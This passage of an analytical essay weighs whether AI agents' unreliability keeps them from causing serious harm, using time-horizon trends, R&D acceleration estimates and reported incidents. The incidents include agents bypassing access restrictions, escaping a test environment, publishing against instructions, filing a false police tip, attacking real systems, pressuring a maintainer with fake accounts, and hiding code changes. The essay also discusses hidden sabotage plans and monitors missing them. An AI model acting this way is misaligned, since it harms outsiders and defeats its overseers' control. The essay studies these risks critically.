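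That calculation treats 40 hours as the agent's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An argument about *reliable* decisions should use a higher success rate. The table assumes that GPT-6 Astra had a 50% horizon of 40 hours in September 2026 and that its success rate falls with task length as GPT-5's did. The last column uses a doubling time of seven months, close to the trend from 2019 to 2025.

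| Success rate | Horizon in September 2026 | 2,000 hours, doubling every 3.6 months | 2,000 hours, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | May 2028 | Early 2030 |
| 80% | 7 hours | Early 2029 | Mid-2031 |
| 99% | 8 minutes | Late 2030 | Late 2034 |

The dates span more than six years. Someone who accepts the recent trend could still expect several years of safety if they think serious harm takes 99% reliability on a year-long project, but not if they think 50% is enough. The 99% row is the least certain, because nobody has measured horizons at that level.

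The starting point is uncertain too. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which covers 13 months of progress at a doubling every 3.6 months. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR's human times come from a small, biased sample of its peers. But even if all the human times were off by a factor of 2.3, the date would move by only about four months.

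Unrealistic tasks are a bigger problem for the extrapolation. The trend comes mainly from tasks that a program can score, and agents do worse on tasks that require judgment. Naam's figures from company logs also show worse performance. METR's data stop at about 30 hours, so nobody knows how much harder a 2,000-hour task is than a 40-hour one. A year-long project may depend on decisions whose results appear only after months, and developers can't generate millions of practice runs of such projects. Companies may also choose to slow down. Anthropic told Mills it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security.

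Progress could also be faster than the trend. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a median of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. By March, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. If the reported 40 hours is right, models reached the high end of the forecast months early.

### AI that speeds up AI research

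Progress would accelerate if AI did more and more of the work of improving AI. METR looked for this at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff reviewed internal data and held about 15 interviews.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

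The main public evidence of acceleration is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. Mowshowitz points out that the public models' scores alone could fit a single jump with no lasting change of pace, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included.

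Outsiders can't check most of the case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR also acknowledges that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models, but found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

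METR reports that AI could not yet make major contributions entirely on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life". This supports the premise that AI can't yet work reliably on its own, and it is better evidence than any public benchmark because it comes from people who saw internal data. But the same investigation found that progress had roughly doubled. An unreliable agent can still speed up research if experts set its tasks and discard its failures. So the failures this argument relies on may do little to slow the research that would remove them.

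### From faster progress to faster researchers

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must be helping individual researchers for overall progress to double. Progress comes from more computing power for training and from better methods that get more out of it. If computing power keeps growing at the old rate, better methods have to supply all of the extra progress. They must then arrive three times as fast if they used to account for half of overall progress, or 2.5 times as fast if they accounted for two thirds.

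Finding better methods takes both labor and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labor. Speeding up discovery two to three times would then take four to nine times as much labor. New methods also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten times as much labor. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times.

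The result depends heavily on the starting estimate. If progress had sped up by a factor of only 1.3, the low end of METR's range, the same steps would give a labor gain of slightly more than twofold before the adjustment for harder discoveries. Self-reports don't establish which estimate is right, given METR's doubts about such surveys. A tenfold gain is also hard to reconcile with the failure rates in OpenAI's logs, unless researchers run many agents at once and lose little time on the failures. Anthropic's agents may also be better than OpenAI's.

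### A threshold crossed within months

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra explains that the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is plausibly the cause.

Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

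METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, and in an amended filing on November 10 it said it had done so. Anthropic based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

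The company's assessment changed from "not yet" to "met" in three months. Some of that change reflects a judgment about the future, and the estimates were close to the threshold all along. Even so, anyone who took the August statement to describe a lasting limit would have had to abandon that view by November.

### How far the forecasts differ

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, changed its forecasts mainly because of METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would choose its AI researchers alone over the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier,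 Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

The group attributes a 1.7-fold acceleration to AI and uses several methods to project it forward. Extrapolating from the recent improvement in research judgment gives July or September 2027, from the share of work that Anthropic has automated, late 2027, and from the gains reported by Anthropic's staff, mid-2028. These methods rely heavily on data from the same company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Even the most aggressive version of the group's own model had assigned less than a 4% chance to an acceleration this large by November. The group then kept only the model's runs that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. That forecast deserves limited confidence because it comes from rare runs of a model that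 gave the present acceleration such a low probability, and the group calls its analysis of the miss highly preliminary.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, changed position for a different reason. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was the speed of progress in mathematics. If that progress is fast mainly because proofs can be checked, progress could be much slower in fields without such checks.

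The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion that Patel published on November 27, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that before 2029 an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will produce systems better than any human expert. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040.

These forecasts concern different events, so their dates aren't directly comparable. But even Erdil's 20% is too high for an argument that needs the third premise to be nearly certain. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe. If the premise fails, other protections could still prevent a catastrophe, but to reduce 20% to 0.1% they would have to work 199 times out of 200, and the safety case would then rest mainly on them.

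A particular system's inability can still justify using it for a short time. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they triple in about six months, so a test from June would be a poor guide to December's models. METR's judgment that catastrophic risk was low applied only to the models Anthropic had on July 15.

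## Whether serious harm requires reliable agents

The inability argument's second premise is that the gravest harms require long chains of sound decisions. That depends on what a failure costs. A thief trying car doors loses almost nothing when one is locked, but a single wrong figure can expose someone who has falsified a bank's accounts for a year. Harms from AI agents differ in the same way:

| Kind of harm | What it requires | Effect of unreliability |
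|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts, such as break-ins at many organizations | One success among many cheap tries | Protects little, unless defenders notice the failures and respond |
| A single bad action, such as deleting important records | Wide access and one wrong decision | Makes the harm more likely |
| A hidden plan, such as months of sabotage inside a company | Many steps without a mistake that someone notices | Protects a lot |

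### Fifty attempts and twenty steps

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds with probability $1-0.95^{50}$, or 92%. An agent that must complete 20 steps at 95% accuracy per step, with no chance to repair an error, succeeds with probability $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. An unreliable attacker can therefore have much better odds than a reliable planner if the attacker can try many times and needs only one success, while the planner must get every step right.

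The 92% figure assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose an attack always works on the one organization in twenty that has left a known flaw open, and never works on any other. Fifty attempts on one randomly chosen organization then have a 5% chance of any success, the same as a single attempt. But one attempt on each of 50 randomly chosen organizations still has a 92% chance of at least one success, so repetition most helps attackers who don't care whom they hit.

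Repetition also helps less if defenders notice failures. If each failed attempt has a 10% chance of alerting someone who stops the whole campaign, the chance of success drops from 92% to 34%.

A long plan's chance of success can be higher than 36%, because some steps may allow retries. Suppose an agent can do 17 of the 20 steps in private, check each result and try each step up to three times. Then only the other three steps have to work the first time.

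| Situation | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 50 independent attempts at 5% each | 92% |
| The same, with a 10% chance that each failure ends the campaign | 34% |
| 20 steps at 95% each, no second chances | 36% |
| The same, with up to three tries at 17 of the steps | 86% |

What matters for a plan is therefore less its length than the number of steps that allow no second try.

Agents have also become more persistent. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes the limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it. If each try has a 5% chance of success, an agent that stops after one failure succeeds 5% of the time, while an equally skilled agent that tries up to 50 times succeeds 92% of the time.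 Giving up early was one of the failures that hurt agents in the simulated shops, so training agents to persist can make them more useful but also remove a protection against harm.

### Attacks on many organizations

Cyberattacks are the clearest case of harm through repeated attempts. In November 2026, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC, 2026), warned about attackers using AI agents. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency had seen a rise in these attacks across several sectors since September. The agents exploited no new weaknesses, and their tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities. But they worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, reports that some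 attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold for later activity.

These attacks did not require reliable agents. The NCSC considers nearly everything it has seen preventable with good security practice, which is reassuring for organizations that follow it. But an attacker who can try thousands of organizations needs to find only a few that do not follow it.

The attacks are also noisy, so defenders can detect them easily for now, though the agency warns that future tools may be stealthier. Because noisy attacks are the easiest to count, the known cases may make attackers' agents look clumsier than they are.

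"Marked rise" leaves the size of the increase unclear. As late as November 3, experts had not seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly discovered weaknesses, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). Both findings can be true, since AI-assisted attacks can become more common even if most of the newly discovered weaknesses are never exploited.

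The lack of originality may not last. The NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) on December 1. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, in which the testers had not planted a flaw. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had used a previously unknown flaw to leave a test environment and then reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The November findings therefore describe what attackers were doing with the tools they had, which is less than the best models can do.

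An attacker's mistakes don't always help the victim. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes an AI-run ransomware attack in which the model may have made up the payment address. If so, a victim who paid would have lost the money without the attacker receiving it. A security specialist told Axios that someone with no ransomware skills might be able to run the same kind of operation.

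### One bad action

On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Its task was to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them 81 days later. They then found it in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam and had never reached them.

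A small model caused this incident by submitting one form, and the site's spam filter limited the harm more than the model's lack of ability did. A more believable tip might have wasted detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported this kind of behavior on October 9. In other cases, Claude exploited a basic software flaw or got around restrictions on access to data. US government agencies ran some of the websites involved. Anthropic judges that the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact, and attributes most of them to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company has cut off live web access for its internal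 evaluations.

Even very rare errors matter when agents do a great deal of work. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reviews 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude gained unauthorized access to real systems belonging to three organizations. The other 99.996% of runs caused no such incident, a rate within the range that Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan want for high-stakes autonomous work. That rate may overstate the models' safety, because many runs probably never gave Claude a real system to attack.

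Some actions can't be undone. OpenAI's persistent model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to share its results only on the company's internal Slack, but the contest's instructions asked for public submissions, and the model followed those. It spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on external access and then published its method. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record entries cited it, including one from Claude Opus 4.7. Leaking a training trick did little damage, but leaking a customer's medical records in the same way would have been serious.

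OpenAI suspended access to the model after this and similar incidents. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training them to remember better kept them aligned for longer. OpenAI doesn't attribute the published method to forgetting, but the finding weakens the case for treating poor memory as a protection, because an agent that loses track of its instructions also loses track of the limits on what it may do.

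The damage a bad action does depends largely on what the agent can access. When OpenAI replayed a few of the earlier situations with new safeguards, they caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop on a machine, but the command timed out before it ran. It would have been a nuisance on a research machine but could be dangerous on a hospital's server.

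### Plans that must stay hidden

The premise that serious harm requires reliable agents is most convincing for a plan that has to stay secret for months. An agent that sabotages safety research or prepares to escape its developer's control can't just discard a failed attempt and try again if someone has seen it.

Suppose the plan takes 180 days and the agent has a 1% chance each day of making a mistake that could reveal it. If people notice every such mistake, the plan stays hidden with probability $0.99^{180}$, or about 16%. Current agents make mistakes far more often than that on long jobs, though only some of those mistakes would reveal a plan.

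If people notice only a tenth of the revealing mistakes, the agent's chance of staying hidden rises from 16% to 84%, the same as if the agent were ten times more careful. Unreliability therefore protects people only to the extent that someone notices the mistakes.

Real incidents have gone unnoticed for a long time even when nobody was hiding them. In late July, Anthropic looked through its records and found break-ins dating back to April. Two of the three organizations had not noticed anything, and Anthropic had not yet been able to reach the third. The police's own checks did not uncover the false tip either.

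There is little evidence so far that models pursue hidden plans in the real world. Anthropic found in September that the models in its cybersecurity incidents stayed within the exercise they had been given. Each incident involved a single copy of Claude, which never tried to coordinate with other agents or conceal what it had done. OpenAI's model deliberately got past a security scanner in one case, but it openly described this to the user and in its reasoning.

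Other evidence is less reassuring. In a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had switched off the usual cyber safeguards, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the institute reports no resulting harm. The model deceived outsiders without a plan lasting months. In simulated case studies, Anthropic has also seen agents alter records and hide code changes from the people they worked for, though simulations may exaggerate such behavior or miss some of it.

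Monitoring can also miss a plan whose steps each look harmless. OpenAI now uses a monitor that follows an entire session and can pause it. Several weeks after restoring access, OpenAI had not observed any serious circumvention of its safeguards. That is encouraging, but a few weeks of limited internal use would provide little evidence about a plan designed to take six months.

The damage recorded so far has mostly been limited, largely because of human intervention and ordinary precautions. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, says human review and good security practice were critical to limiting the damage in the UK AI Security Institute's incident. That is a good reason to keep such precautions, but it doesn't support the inability argument, because the agents had already taken the harmful actions by the time the precautions worked.

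### People who supply the judgment

An agent with poor judgment can still be dangerous if a capable person directs it. The person picks the target, decides which results look promising and takes over when the agent gets stuck, while the agent does the slow work.

A person could divide the same 20-step plan into four blocks of five steps, check each block, and have the agent repeat any block it gets wrong, up to three attempts per block. At 95% per step, the agent completes a block correctly 77% of the time on each attempt. With the checks, the chance of completing all four blocks rises from 36% to 95%, and the person makes at most 12 checks. As before, this works only if the checks are accurate and failed attempts neither do lasting damage nor alert anyone.

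OpenAI's researchers already use agents in much this way for legitimate work and value them highly, even though the agents often fail. A criminal group could benefit from using agents in the same way. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals.

Safety arguments about autonomous agents may not cover such groups. When Anthropic (2025) argued that its models from that summer posed no significant risk of sabotage, it limited the argument to harms caused largely by the model's own actions and excluded those in which people's harmful intentions play a central role. The exclusion is reasonable, since misuse calls for other safeguards, but evidence that a model can't carry out a plan alone is weak evidence about what it can do with expert help.

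A human partner helps less with plans that must stay secret. People can choose when the agent acts and review its work before anyone else sees it, but each additional person who knows about the plan might reveal it.

### Knowing the facts and deciding badly

In some of the recent incidents, as in the furnishing agent's overspending, the model had the important fact and still chose badly. In one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 was wrongly told that it had no internet access. Early on, it reasoned that if the internet were real, its next step would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that everything was simulated, partly because the date was 2026. It went ahead and did not reconsider, even when real systems responded.

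Anthropic regards these incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values, since the instructions were wrong and the task was to break in. That explains the model's initial confusion but doesn't fully explain its later behavior. When Anthropic edited the record to make it clearer that the situation was real, Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm. In its four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognized that the system was real but never stopped for that reason. A newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic cautions that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison.

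The UK AI Security Institute came closer to a controlled test by replaying its own incident. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, even though the model often answered, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Questions about right and wrong alone would therefore not have revealed the problem.

The same gap can do harm without any attack. Imagine a lender whose agent reviews 10,000 loan applications and gives too little weight to a disclosed risk in 2% of them, or 200 applications. An auditor who tests the agent by asking what the files contain gets correct answers and may conclude that it read them carefully. If other lenders use the same model, their agents may misjudge the same kind of risk, so a second opinion from one of them would offer little protection.

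In this case the agent's unreliable decisions cause the harm, and its good recall makes the harm worse by giving people a reason to trust it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organizations to keep unreliable systems out of important positions. To do that, the lender has to check the agent's past decisions against what an expert would have decided, because asking it about the facts won't reveal the problem.
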